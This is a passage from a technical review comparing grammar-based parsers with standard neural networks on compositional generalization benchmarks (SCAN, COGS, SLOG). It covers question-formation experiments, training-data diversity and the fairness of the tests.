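The weights w are positive and sum to 1, s is the content of the new root, and each T is a weighted mixture of the trees in memory. A Transformer determines all of these. The machine then adds O to memory, and the last tree it makes is the answer. If training pushes one weight close to 1, the step becomes almost an exact symbolic operation. For string inputs, memory starts with a one-node tree for each word, and "cons" is the only operation allowed.

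Soulos and colleagues compared the machine with Transformers trained from scratch. These are the best of five runs on SCAN, in percent:

| SCAN test | Transformer | with relative positions and shared layers | tree machine, parsed outputs | tree machine, flat outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a word seen in one training example | 8 | 11 | 99 | 87 |
| a word never seen | 0 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| longer outputs | 7 | 19 | 75 | 6 |
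| a withheld phrase pattern | 100 | 100 | 95 | 98 |
| very different combinations | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The machine was far better with new words. On a task that involved translating programs from one language to another, it scored 61% when a variable was given a name absent from training, while both Transformers scored 3%. Its results on structure were much less consistent. It reached 75% on longer outputs only when a hand-written parser had turned SCAN's action sequences into trees for training. When the actions were just the leaves of an evenly branching tree, accuracy fell to 6%.

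On GeoQuery, the machine scored lower than a standard Transformer even on a random split (73% against 88%), and the gap was larger on new query patterns (20% against 79%). Soulos and colleagues attribute this to the small training sets, which contain about 500 varied questions written by people. The results are also consistent with the idea that strong biases help most when the data closely follow the structure those biases assume.

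This bias is hard to call weak, because the machine relies on exact tree operations at run time. Those operations are symbolic scaffolding, just as the stack in NeSS is. The machine does lack a grammar to specify which phrases to join, and its Transformer can still learn a bad sequence of operations. Blending the operations avoids the search that NeSS needs in training, but it doesn't make the bias weaker.

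Tree regularization, a lighter way to use trees, adds a penalty to a language model's ordinary training on next-word prediction. The penalty grows when the model's internal vectors fail to reflect the phrases that a parser found in the sentence. The architecture stays the same, and the model needs no parser after training. The model can still depart from the trees where doing so improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The bias at run time is therefore weak, but someone still has to supply explicit trees for training, as in STEP.

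### Do networks need trees to form questions?

English yes-or-no questions offer a cleaner test of whether a network needs trees, because two simple rules fit the same training data:

```
training     My walrus does move.
             →  Does my walrus move?

test         My walrus who doesn't sing does move.
  hierarchical rule   →  Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?
  linear rule         →  Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?
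```

The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front, which requires knowing that "who doesn't sing" is part of the subject. The linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules but still learn the hierarchical one, so they must have an innate preference for it. Other linguists dispute how rare such sentences are.

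McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks on data that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. A second task asked for past-tense sentences in the present tense. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "swims" if the verb agrees with its subject, and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. A network with a general preference for hierarchy should choose the hierarchical rule in both tasks. These are median scores over 100 runs, where a low score means that the network followed the linear rule:

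| Network | Questions: right first word | Tense: right main verb |
|---|---|---|
| GRU (a gated recurrent network) | 1% | 4% |
| GRU with attention based on position | 78% | 0% |
| ON-LSTM, which forms its own approximate trees | 5% | 5% |
| GRU reading sentences with brackets around phrases | 35% | 0% |
| tree network with correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| tree network with the same branching for every sentence | 5% | 7% |

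Several networks without trees preferred the hierarchical rule for questions, but none did so for tense. Only the tree network with correct trees consistently preferred the hierarchical rule. The last row shows that a tree-shaped network wasn't enough on its own, and the bracketed sentences show that marking the correct phrases with extra symbols in the text wasn't enough either. The tree network could still learn the linear rule, and it learned that rule just as well when McCoy and colleagues gave it data that clearly followed it.

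This result supports explicit trees less strongly than it seems to, because the successful network was given the correct tree for the output sentence as well as the input. The tree of the correct question contains some information about word order that a child forming a question doesn't have. McCoy and colleagues also tested only recurrent and tree networks. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) later found that Transformers also strongly prefer the linear rule, and attributed the success of large Transformers on tests of syntax to their enormous training sets.

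### Ordinary Transformers that prefer the hierarchical rule

Those Transformers learned only to produce the output from the input. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared this with language modeling, in which the network also learns to predict every word of the input. With language modeling, Transformers put the right auxiliary first in about 75% of English test questions, and they also did well on German questions, passives and two agreement tasks. None of the four other training objectives worked consistently. A GRU trained as a language model also came to prefer the hierarchical rule for questions, so the preference isn't specific to Transformers.

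Training time also mattered. Shikhar Murty and colleagues had reported in 2023 that Transformers adopt the hierarchical rule long after they have mastered the training data, so earlier experiments that stopped at mastery would have missed the change. Ahuja and colleagues found the same delay, although models trained on other objectives still failed to adopt the rule after equally long training.

Why should predicting the input help? To move one auxiliary, the linear rule is simpler. But a language model also has to predict the words of sentences such as "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", which appear in the training data as sentences to copy. The same kinds of phrase recur in several positions, and verbs agree with subjects that may be several words away. A hierarchical grammar can describe all this with fewer rules. Ahuja and colleagues made the idea precise for a simple agreement task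 by comparing grammars G on data D with

p(G | D) ∝ p(G) p(D | G).

The prior p(G) is higher for simpler grammars, and p(D | G) is higher for grammars that fit the data closely. Transformers generalized hierarchically where the product of the two was higher for a hierarchical grammar, but not in a case where it was higher for a grammar for the linear rule. This is a correlation across a few artificial datasets, but it suggests that the preference for hierarchical generalization comes from the network and the data together.

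DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, scored whole sentences, which makes the plain Transformer look worse. Their small Transformer, also trained as a language model, tended to start English questions with the right auxiliary but was more likely to produce the complete sentence predicted by the linear rule than the correct one. They then replaced one attention layer with a soft stack, which represents many possible sequences of pushes and pops at once. Trained on plain sentences without trees, this version wrote the entire question correctly 32% of the time, whereas networks without trees had typically scored 0%. On a version of the tense task, however, it still favored the linear rule, so even a built-in stack didn't make it as consistent as McCoy and colleagues' tree network.

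The preference is unstable in ordinary networks. The 75% average on English questions includes runs with perfect scores and runs that did much worse, although the runs differed only in their random seed. One network can also contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues took a Transformer partway through training, when it got 30% of the test questions right, and switched off selected attention heads without changing any weights. One selection left a subnetwork that got 100% right, another left one that got 0%, and both kinds of subnetwork generally remained until the end of training.

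More informative data removed most of this instability. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000, the full network reached perfect accuracy within a few thousand steps. They also no longer found a subnetwork that followed the linear rule, even after an extensive search.

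## New sentence structures: grammar-based parsers against standard networks

Csordás and colleagues' improved Transformer scored 0% on all three structural categories of COGS: subjects like "the cake on the plate", deeper stacks of prepositional phrases, and deeper nesting of clauses. LeAR, which builds a tree for every sentence, scored 93%, 99% and 100% on them. This contrast is the strongest evidence that networks need explicit grammars.

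LeAR's operations were tailored to each dataset, so a parser designed for other purposes is a fairer test. In *Compositional generalization with a broad-coverage semantic parser*, Weißenhorn, Donatelli and Koller (2022) adapted AM-Parser, which already worked well on naturally occurring text.

### How AM-Parser works

One network gives each word a type, which is a small fragment of meaning with labeled empty slots. Another network predicts which words combine and how. Fixed algebraic rules then assemble the fragments, using just two operations. Apply fills an empty slot, and Modify attaches extra information without filling one. Here is a simplified version for "The boy wants to sleep soundly":

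```
wants     want(who: s, what: v)      slots s and v are empty
sleep     sleep(who: s)              slot s is empty
soundly   manner: sound              attaches to another fragment
boy       boy                        no empty slots

Modify    sleep + soundly   →  sleep(who: s, manner: sound)
Apply v   want + sleep      →  want(who: s, what: sleep(who: s, manner: sound))
Apply s   want + boy        →  want(who: boy, what: sleep(who: boy, manner: sound))
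```

When "want" and "sleep" combine, their two s slots merge, so the last step makes the boy both the one who wants and the one who sleeps. Apply works the same way whether it inserts "the cake" or "the cake on the plate", so a new kind of subject needs no new rule, provided the networks choose the right fragments and links.

### Results on COGS

These are accuracies in percent. Both AM-Parser rows use BERT, a pretrained Transformer that turns each word into a vector reflecting its context.

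| System | Subject with a prepositional phrase | Deeper prepositional phrases | Deeper clauses | Lexical categories | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Parser, enlarged training set | 78 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| AM-Parser, standard training set | 72 | 97 | 100 | 76 | 78 |
| LeAR, standard training set | 93 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| T5 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 97 | 83 |
| BART | 0 | 12 | 0 | 91 | 79 |
| BART given the correct tree | 0 | 8 | 5 | 93 | 80 |

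AM-Parser's overall score of 98.4% depended on an enlarged training set with 100 examples of each new word instead of one. On the standard set, the score fell to 78.3% and varied widely between runs. Nearly all of the loss was lexical. The parser typically produced the right formula with the wrong word in it, such as "kennel" for "hedgehog", while its average on the structural categories fell only from 92.1% to 89.6%. Standard networks instead make most of their errors on the structural categories.

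AM-Parser also needed a feature encoding the distance between words. Without it, accuracy on deeper prepositional phrases dropped from 99% to 41%, while accuracy on deeper clauses stayed at 100%. Weißenhorn and colleagues attribute this difference to the two operations, Apply and Modify. A verb like "said" has one slot for a clause, so Apply leaves no doubt about where the clause goes. Modify can attach any number of phrases to any noun, so the network has to learn the COGS convention that each phrase belongs to the noun just before it.

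### Giving BART the correct tree

*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* tested whether BART fails only because it can't identify the structure of a new sentence. In both training and testing, it replaced each sentence with its correct tree, written as a bracketed string such as "(NP (Det a) (N rose))". BART still scored only 0%, 8% and 5% on the structural categories. The trees did raise its accuracy from 55% to 98% when a name that had appeared only in isolation was used as an object.

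McCoy and colleagues found a similar result with bracketed sentences in their question experiments. BART processes a bracketed tree as just another string, and a new kind of subject makes that string unfamiliar too. AM-Parser's advantage therefore comes from its built-in operations on trees, which BART would have to learn.

Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, had BART and T5 output each sentence's syntax tree instead. The models scored between 0% and 22% on the structural categories, while a parser with trees built in scored between 84% and 98%. Sentence length can't explain all of this gap, because the sentences with new subjects are no longer than the training sentences.

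Yao and Koller also tested a much simpler task, giving the part of speech of each word in order. BART and T5 still scored between 0% and 19%. For "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 labeled "on" as a verb and wrote eleven labels for nine words. A table that gives each word its most frequent label in the training data scored between 92% and 100%. The table follows the rule of one label per word, which they count as structural knowledge, though it is far weaker than a grammar. At least some of the failures on new structures therefore come from a more basic problem with writing the output, which a weaker constraint could fix.

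### Types with a direction

AM-Parser's operations ignore word order. In July 2026, Wei replaced them with types from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), in which a word's type determines what it combines with and on which side. An intransitive verb has the type S\NP, meaning it combines with a noun phrase (NP) on its left to form a sentence (S). A transitive verb has the type (S\NP)/NP, so it first combines with a noun phrase on its right.

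Here is how Wei's parser handles "the cat beside a car was chased", after it removes "the", "a" and "was":

```
cat     beside     car     chased
NP      PP/NP      NP      PASS_TV  (passive transitive verb)

beside + car                  PP/NP + NP      →  NP\NP
cat + [beside car]            NP + NP\NP      →  NP     cat.nmod.beside(cat, car)
[cat beside car] + chased     NP + PASS_TV    →  S      chase.theme(chased, cat)
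```

Together, the formulas on the right mean that the cat is beside the car and that someone chased the cat. In training, nouns modified by prepositional phrases follow the verb, as in "the dog chased the cat beside a car". The second step produces an ordinary noun phrase, so the third works just as it would for "the cat was chased", without a special rule for subjects that contain prepositional phrases.

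The system has 26 types and 37 rules for combining them. BERT's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the roughly 30,000 weights used to choose the types. Wei designed the inventory for COGS and SLOG, and 19 of the rules are for relative clauses and questions.

An earlier system, described in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, April 2026), learns how to combine the types. It gives each word a vector, which a small network repeatedly updates using the vectors on either side. The network applies the same update at every position for up to 60 steps, so information moves through the sentence one word per step.

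The title overstates the result. The network learned its own way of combining types, but its training targets came from a hand-designed grammar. Wei derived the types from the correct logical forms, parsed those types with fixed rules, and trained the system to reproduce the types at the start and end of each parse. A fixed parser also converts the predicted types into logical forms.

### Overall scores on SLOG

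| System | Pretrained network | Accuracy on SLOG |
|---|---|---|
| T5 (2023) | T5-base | 40.6% |
| LLaMA (2023) | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 40.1% |
| AM-Parser (2023) | BERT | 70.8% |
| learned combinations (April 2026) | BERT | 67.3% |
| directed types (July 2026) | BERT-base | 75.9% |
| directed types (July 2026) | DeBERTa-v3-large | 90.7% |

T5 and LLaMA, both old models, generated the logical form directly. All the grammar-based systems scored far higher, even with the much smaller BERT.

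The comparison among the grammar-based systems is less clear. With BERT, directed types beat AM-Parser by five points, but the standard deviation between runs was 6.4 points for directed types and 4.3 for AM-Parser. Directed types scored 90.7% with DeBERTa, but nobody ran AM-Parser with DeBERTa, so this score doesn't show that directed types are a better grammar. DeBERTa-v3-large was the best of nine networks Wei tried. The other eight scored between 69.8% and 79.9%, and two of the larger ones did worse than their smaller versions.

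### Deeper nesting

SLOG's training sentences have up to two levels of nesting, or exactly four. Its test sentences have three levels, or between five and twelve. Scores are in percent.

| Test | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser, BERT | Directed types, BERT | Directed types, DeBERTa | Learned combinations, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prepositional phrases, depth 3 | 93.1 | 98.9 | 100 | 96.8 | 99.1 | 100 |
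| prepositional phrases, 5–12 | 16.6 | 20.6 | 100 | 94.3 | 97.8 | 100 |
| clauses, depth 3 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 100 | 18.8 | 81.9 | 100 |
| clauses, 5–12 | 5.3 | 12.1 | 100 | 17.7 | 64.8 | 100 |
| center embedding, depth 3 | 64.1 | 50.7 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| center embedding, 5–12 | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 80.6 | 99.3 | 100 |

AM-Parser was almost perfect at every depth, including on sentences whose logical forms were longer than any in training. T5 and LLaMA had trouble even with some sentences at depth three, which is shallower than the deepest training examples.

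The low scores of directed types on nested clauses show that having the right rules isn't enough. The rule that joins one clause to another is the same at depth three as at depth twelve, so the errors probably come from the network that assigns the types. Individual runs with BERT scored anywhere from 0% to 99.6%. One run with DeBERTa scored 2.7% on clauses at depth three, although its scores on most other categories were normal.

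### Modifiers in new positions

In the training data, prepositional phrases and relative clauses modify only direct objects or nouns that stand alone, while in the tests they modify subjects and indirect objects.

| Test | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser, BERT | Directed types, BERT | Directed types, DeBERTa | Learned combinations, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prepositional phrase on indirect object | 53.8 | 71.2 | 90.4 | 97.6 | 99.3 | 100 |
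| prepositional phrase on subject | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 | 92.8 | 94.5 | 0 |
| relative clause on indirect object | 36.6 | 55.0 | 74.4 | 78.4 | 95.7 | 100 |
| relative clause on subject | 0.2 | 29.5 | 55.8 | 61.9 | 52.0 | 4.7 |

Li and colleagues, who built SLOG, found that the difficulty depends on whether the modifier separates a verb from one of its arguments. T5 scored 97.5% on sentences like "A fish was given to a cat on the mat", where "on the mat" comes last, but 9.7% on sentences like "Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish", where it separates "gave" from "a fish". The Transformers often linked a verb to the nearest noun, taking "the mat" as the subject in "A cat on the mat froze".

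AM-Parser had a milder form of the same problem. It scored 93.6% on the first kind of sentence and 77.9% on the second, but only 57.6% on modified subjects. Its algebra can build all of these sentences, but a neural network predicts which words to link. In the COGS experiments, AM-Parser also tended to treat the noun nearest the verb as its subject. In "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", it marked the house, not the baby, as the one screaming.

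### Gaps and questions

The remaining seven categories ask about new parts of a sentence or leave a gap in a new place.

| Test | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser, BERT | Directed types, BERT | Directed types, DeBERTa | Learned combinations, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the cat that Emma gave a cake to" | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 96.9 | 97.8 | 100 |
| "Who did Noah give the cake to?" | 0.4 | 73.5 | 41.4 | 71.4 | 99.7 | 0 |
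| "Who wanted to sleep?" | 98.1 | 93.3 | 99.8 | 77.8 | 91.9 | 99.2 |
| "Who was helped by Emma?" | 100 | 15.3 | 100 | 85.9 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| "What did Emma give to the cat?" | 98.5 | 8.6 | 29.4 | 96.3 | 99.6 | 0 |
| "What did the cat on a table see?" | 36.8 | 20.8 | 55.6 | 73.9 | 84.5 | 41.4 |
| "What did Emma say that the cat found?" | 24.9 | 3.0 | 0 | 48.4 | 84.7 | 0 |

AM-Parser scored 0% on two categories in all five runs. Wei attributes both scores to the algebra lacking the necessary operations. Li and colleagues examined the parser's internal trees and give a different explanation.

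In "What did Emma say that the cat found?", the link from "found" to "what" crosses the link that marks "say" as the main verb. Li and colleagues used a version of AM-Parser that can build only trees without crossing links, so it could never get these questions right, however well it was trained. A version that allows crossing links scored 36%, but did worse on most other categories. LeAR's trees have the same restriction, and Li and colleagues expect it to have similar trouble on SLOG.

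For "the cat that Emma gave a cake to", Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the network that chooses the word types. The correct fragment for "gave" is rare in training, and the network chose a common one instead. So only one of the two zero scores comes from something missing in the symbolic part. That score is still a serious warning about explicit grammars, because if the designers leave out a structure, the parser cannot produce it until someone changes the design.

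### Does direction explain the gains?

With BERT, directed types scored an average of 29.9 points higher than AM-Parser on five categories that Wei links to direction (the four with modifiers and the one with a gap in a relative clause). They scored an average of 31.9 points lower on the six depth categories. Wei takes this pattern as evidence that direction caused the gains.

The pattern is less consistent than the averages suggest. Relative clauses with a gap after "to" account for about two thirds of the total gain, and AM-Parser's zero on them seems to come from rare word types. Wei's inventory also includes a special type specifically for this construction. Without the gap category, the average gain on modifiers is 13 points, most of it from subjects with prepositional phrases. Nested clauses account for about 85% of the loss on depth.

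Wei didn't test the same system without direction, arguing that removing it would mean redesigning the types and rules. The two parsers also differ in their training and in how they produce the final meaning. Direction plausibly explains the gain on subjects, but these results don't isolate its effect.

### Fixed rules against learned ones

Wei's two systems allow a closer comparison, since both use BERT and nearly the same types. On subjects with prepositional phrases, the system with fixed combination rules scored 92.8% and the one with learned combinations scored 0%. The fixed rule that joins "cat" to "beside a car" applies wherever the noun phrase appears in a sentence. In the training data, modified nouns appeared only after a verb, and the learned system did not extend the operation to subjects. On nested clauses, the learned system did better, scoring 100% against about 18% for the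 fixed rules.

The learned system scored at or near 100% on 11 of the 17 categories. Its intermediate scores average over sentence patterns that it handles very differently. For example, it scored 41.4% on questions with modified nouns, which Wei sorted into ten finer patterns. The system got every sentence right in six of these patterns and every sentence wrong in the other four, which all consisted of questions about an object of an active verb.

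Wei attributes these failures to SLOG's training data, which he or she says contain no questions or relative clauses. The claim appears in both papers, but it is wrong. Li and colleagues report that the training set includes "Noah saw the cat that froze", "Who saw the cat?" and "What did Emma see?", plus 100 standalone nouns with relative clauses. Wei even says in the April analysis that the training set has relative clauses after the verb.

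The error overstates the successes, because the systems had already seen relative clauses in training and only had to handle them in new positions. It also weakens the explanation of the failures. The training data already includes questions about the object of an active verb, such as "What did Emma see?", so the learned system's scores of zero need a narrower explanation. One possibility is that verbs like "give" never appear in training questions.

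### How much depends on the output format

The logical forms themselves may be part of the problem. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, argue that the near-zero scores on COGS trace to incidental features of its logical forms. Li and colleagues tested a simpler format on SLOG. "A cat slept" normally becomes cat(x₁) AND sleep.agent(x₂, x₁), with numbers that depend on word positions. The simpler version is sleep(agent=cat). Here are the scores in percent with each format:

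| SLOG test | T5, variables | T5, no variables | LLaMA, variables | LLaMA, no variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all categories | 40.6 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 71.3 |
| prepositional phrase on subject | 0.8 | 73.2 | 28.9 | 93.4 |
| prepositional phrases, depth 5–12 | 16.6 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 90.9 |
| clauses, depth 5–12 | 5.3 | 46.2 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| center embedding, depth 5–12 | 0 | 7.8 | 0 | 9.4 |

The change brought both models to about AM-Parser's overall score. AM-Parser still had a clear lead on depth when Lindemann and colleagues used the same simple format to test STEP, their method of pretraining on tree transformations. Yao and Koller similarly found that T5 did well on new structures in COGS when it answered questions about the sentences in English, but not on a harder version that required it to resolve ambiguous structures.

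The simpler format requires less of a model. It represents "A cat wanted to sleep" the same way as a sentence in which one cat wants a different cat to sleep, and AM-Parser can't produce it, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a model that places the modifier correctly in only one of the formats must have captured some of the structure. On deep center embedding, however, T5 and LLaMA stayed below 10% in both formats.

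Pretraining also complicates the comparison, because T5, LLaMA and the BERT model that the grammar-based parsers rely on were probably all pretrained on text with many subjects like "the cat on the mat". A Transformer that Li and colleagues trained from scratch improved only from 27.1% to 28.7% with the simpler format, and stayed at 0.2% on subjects with prepositional phrases. LeAR, without pretraining, scored 93% on such subjects in COGS, where a Transformer trained from scratch scored 0%. That comparison supports explicit grammars better than any result with pretrained models, but it holds only for the narrow range of sentences in COGS. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* raises the possibility that standard networks learn structure only from more varied training data.

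## Whether more varied training data closes the gap

On SCAN's jump split, only three ordinary verbs appear in longer training commands, so a network has just three examples of how a verb is used. Patel and colleagues suspected that three were too few. They added more verbs that follow the same grammar, such as "swim" and "clap", and dropped old examples so that the training set was no larger than before. "Jump" still appeared only by itself, and the test commands stayed the same.

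Small Transformers and LSTMs, trained from scratch without being told which words were verbs, improved as the number of verbs in the training data rose and eventually got almost every "jump" command right. With enough verbs, a Transformer did well after training on about 2,000 examples, less than a fifth of the original number. In another version, ten verbs appeared only on their own in training and 100 appeared in longer commands. The best Transformer scored 94.5% on commands with those ten verbs.

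The extra verbs changed how the networks represented "jump". Lake and Baroni had found that its vector was unlike those of the other verbs, and Patel and colleagues found that it moved closer to them as the number of verbs increased. They also trained a Transformer on 50 verbs and then on the original SCAN data. The network did very badly on "jump" when this second stage could change every weight, but was nearly perfect when it could change only the word vectors and the output layer. The frozen layers had evidently learned what "twice" and "around" do to any verb, much like a grammar rule containing the symbol V, so the network only had to learn that "jump" was a verb.

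The new verbs helped only if most of them appeared in several commands. In one training set, 10% of the verbs appeared in 500 longer commands each, 30% in ten each, and 60% in only one. Networks struggled with this set, although they handled milder imbalances.

COGS has many more words of each kind than SCAN, which helps explain why standard networks do well on its lexical categories. When Patel and colleagues removed some of those words but kept the number of training examples constant, accuracy fell.

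These results all concern words. SCAN is also an easy benchmark, because each action in an output depends little on the others. Bastings and colleagues warned in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that simple models can therefore score well on it without composing meanings in any interesting way. The structural categories of COGS are a harder test.

### Type diversity

Moisio and colleagues argue that structures are hard for the same reason "jump" was. Their measure, type diversity, counts the different ways phrases of one category are built in the training data. Adding the noun "walrus" makes nouns more diverse but adds no new way to build a noun phrase.

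By this measure, COGS is very uneven. Its word classes range from 20 verbs like "say" to about 400 nouns. It has only three kinds of noun phrase: names, simple phrases like "a cat", and phrases with a prepositional phrase like "a cat on a mat". The training data includes hundreds of nouns as both subjects and objects, but gives little evidence that subjects and objects can have all the same structures.

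Moisio and colleagues tested this explanation on the COGS category for subjects like "the cake on the plate". They kept all such subjects out of the training set and added other kinds of noun phrase. Each row below includes the additions from the rows above it. The scores are averages over 12 runs of a small Transformer without pretraining, shown with their standard deviations.

| Added to the training set | Example | Accuracy |
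|---|---|---|
| more sentences of the old kinds | "Emma painted a cup on a table" | 1.7% (± 1.7) |
| participial phrases in subjects | "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2% (± 4.3) |
| participial phrases in objects | "a cat chasing a mouse" | 16.8% (± 8.5) |
| adjectives | "a big dog" | 26.0% (± 13.7) |
| relative clauses | "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% (± 18.2) |
| plurals | "big dogs" | 69.3% (± 12.7) |
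| seven more verb tenses | "will walk" | 73.3% (± 10.2) |
| two artificial kinds of noun phrase | "the dog a2 a deck" | 92.4% (± 1.9) |

The first row is a control for the amount of data. The additions made the training set about 60% larger, so Moisio and colleagues enlarged the original set by the same amount by swapping new words into its sentences. Accuracy fell from 2.1% to 1.7%. Adding verb tenses is a second control, because it adds variety but no new kinds of noun phrase. It raised average accuracy by four points, well within the variation between runs.

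The results up to 69.3% are strong evidence that a standard network can learn to use a structure in a new position without a grammar or examples of it in that position. The last step is less convincing, because the artificial phrases may have helped by closely resembling the test structure, and not just by making noun phrases more varied. "The dog a2 a deck" has the same word order as "the dog on a deck", and its logical form differs from that of a prepositional phrase mainly in its label. The additions were also made in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show how much relative clauses, for example, would have helped on their own.

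### Words and structures at equal diversity

In COGS, words and structures differ in many ways besides type diversity. SCAN allowed Moisio and colleagues to compare them more evenly. They held out one item at each of three levels, giving the network a single simple example of each:

```
verb                jump                       →  JUMP
verb phrase         walk opposite right        →  RTURN RTURN WALK
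whole command       vp2vp3vp1 walk look run    →  LOOK AND RUN AND WALK
```

The invented word "vp2vp3vp1" means "do the second, third and first of these". Up to 90 other verbs, up to 90 other verb phrase patterns, and up to 16 other command patterns were then added to the training data. One added verb phrase pattern turned "walk avaa left" into LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN. Combining different amounts of each addition gave 120 training sets of roughly equal size, and 14 networks were trained on each.

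At all three levels, accuracy rose from between 0% and about 3% with little diversity in the training data to between 60% and 90% with more. The two structural levels were no harder than the verbs. This contradicts the view that Transformers are especially weak at structure, although these structures are simpler than those in COGS. A single word marks each one, so learning "opposite" partly means learning a new word.

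More varied phrase patterns could raise or lower accuracy on a verb. Adding 90 new verb phrase patterns to the training set raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14% when the set had ten added verbs, but lowered it from 93% to 76% when the set had 90 added verbs. In a training set of fixed size, each new pattern leaves fewer examples of everything else.

### How far the gains reach

On SLOG, which has more varied tests, Moisio and colleagues raised average accuracy only from 27.7% to 47.7%, partly by simplifying the logical forms. Adding participial phrases, adjectives and plurals to the training data raised accuracy on subjects with prepositional phrases from near zero to about 35%, and on moderately deep center embedding from near zero to around 80%. Accuracy on subjects with relative clauses rose only from 0% to 1.8%. The 47.7% average is still well below AM-Parser's 70.8%, though AM-Parser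 used a pretrained network and the two scores cover different sets of categories.

Moisio and colleagues also left out the two COGS categories with deeper recursion and the three deepest ones in SLOG, because the answers there contain variable names that never occur in training. The omission is reasonable, since a network can hardly produce a name for which it has no trained vector. But explicit parsers had their clearest advantage on those sentences, and no one has shown that more varied noun phrases close that part of the gap.

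Moisio and colleagues needed knowledge of the grammar to choose what to add. They knew which category the test structure belonged to, added structures of that category, and put them in both subject and object position. They say they wanted to understand how data affects learning, not to propose a way of improving it. They also point out that their data still lack many kinds of noun phrase found in ordinary English, such as "the cat's owner" and "my friend Bob". Varied text could supply the necessary evidence without anyone selecting it, but they didn't test this.

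### Is the format of the answer to blame?

In *ReCOGS*, Wu and colleagues point to how COGS numbers its variables by word position. The cake in "The cake on the table burned" is x₁, but in training only objects have prepositional phrases, so a low-numbered variable like x₁ never has one. A network can learn this as a pattern in the outputs and then fail to produce the correct answer, even if it has identified who did what.

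Even trivial changes to the format can affect accuracy. Each variable was written as an x, an underscore and a number. Removing the x and the underscore raised a Transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences whose object was a name seen only in isolation during training. That change did little to help the model handle new sentence structures, so Wu and colleagues also altered the sentences. They inserted filler words such as "um", which shift the variables' numbers, and moved some objects to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was sold." Accuracy on sentences whose subjects contained prepositional phrases rose from 0% to 20.5%.

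They got larger gains by adding participial phrases like "a man painting the spaceship". Moisio and colleagues doubted that word order or variable numbers explained those gains, and repeated the experiment with participial phrases in subjects only:

| Participial phrases appear in | with their own label | with the label of prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|
| subjects and objects | 32.0% | 83.8% |
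| subjects only | 0.2% | 81.8% |

When the new phrases had their own label, putting them in subjects was not enough, which suggests that the lack of modifiers on low-numbered variables was not the only obstacle. Training also had to include the new phrases in objects, where prepositional phrases occur, which gave the network a basis for grouping the two kinds of phrase together. When both kinds had the same label, "painting" was in effect another preposition, and the network needed only lexical generalization.

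The format still accounts for part of the difficulty. On SLOG questions like "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", networks often wrote the question mark that stands for the unknown person in two roles instead of one. They made this error in 63.2% of answers when the parts of the logical form followed word order, but in only 18.1% when the jacket came earlier in the logical form.

### Is the test fair?

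A learner that has seen modified nouns only as objects has no direct evidence that they can be subjects. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Cases and colleagues, 2019) proposes a formal standard for what a test can fairly require. The standard is based on a hypothetical simple learner that breaks every example into functions and arguments and records each pair in a table. A training set is fair if the resulting table contains every entry the test requires. Testing new nouns as subjects is fair because all simple noun phrases have the same logical form, but testing "the cake on the plate" as a subject is not, because that phrase has a different logical form and the table has no entry for it in that position.

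Moisio and colleagues agree that a test that meets this standard is fair, but deny that a fair test must meet it. They note that Geiger and colleagues describe the standard as "sufficient" in one place and as a "minimal requirement" in another. If it were a requirement, no test of structural generalization would be fair. Yet people understand long subjects whose exact structure they have never encountered. When Kim and Linzen introduced COGS, they made the related point that even someone who has heard many modified subjects has probably not heard one in every possible position, such as inside a clause nested in another clause.

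In 2025, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts went further, arguing that this COGS category is not a well-posed problem. They showed that lexical generalization becomes harder when the held-out word is distributed less like other words of its class. Structural generalization becomes easier when training includes some of the test sentences. Pretrained language models, whose training data already included such subjects, handle them without trouble. Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that the structural category is harder than the lexical categories it was compared with.

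Jabbar and colleagues are right that the original COGS training set fits both a language that allows modified subjects and one that forbids them, so a standard network's failure there is weak evidence of a general inability. Because of the same gap in the data, Wei's system with learned combinations scored 0% on modified subjects, despite scoring 100% on all 18 lexical categories of COGS and learning from targets that a grammar had produced. LeAR and AM-Parser handled most modified subjects after training on the same kind of data because their built-in operations favor the language that allows them. A plain Transformer reached 69.3% when its training data included evidence from other noun phrases.

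### Which property of the data matters?

Researchers have measured variety in different ways. Keysers and colleagues, who built CFQ, compare the training and test sets directly, using two measures that run from 0 to 1. Atom divergence measures how differently the two sets use individual elements, and compound divergence measures how differently they combine them. Networks did worse on CFQ as compound divergence rose, and Keysers and colleagues took this measure to capture the core difficulty of systematic generalization.

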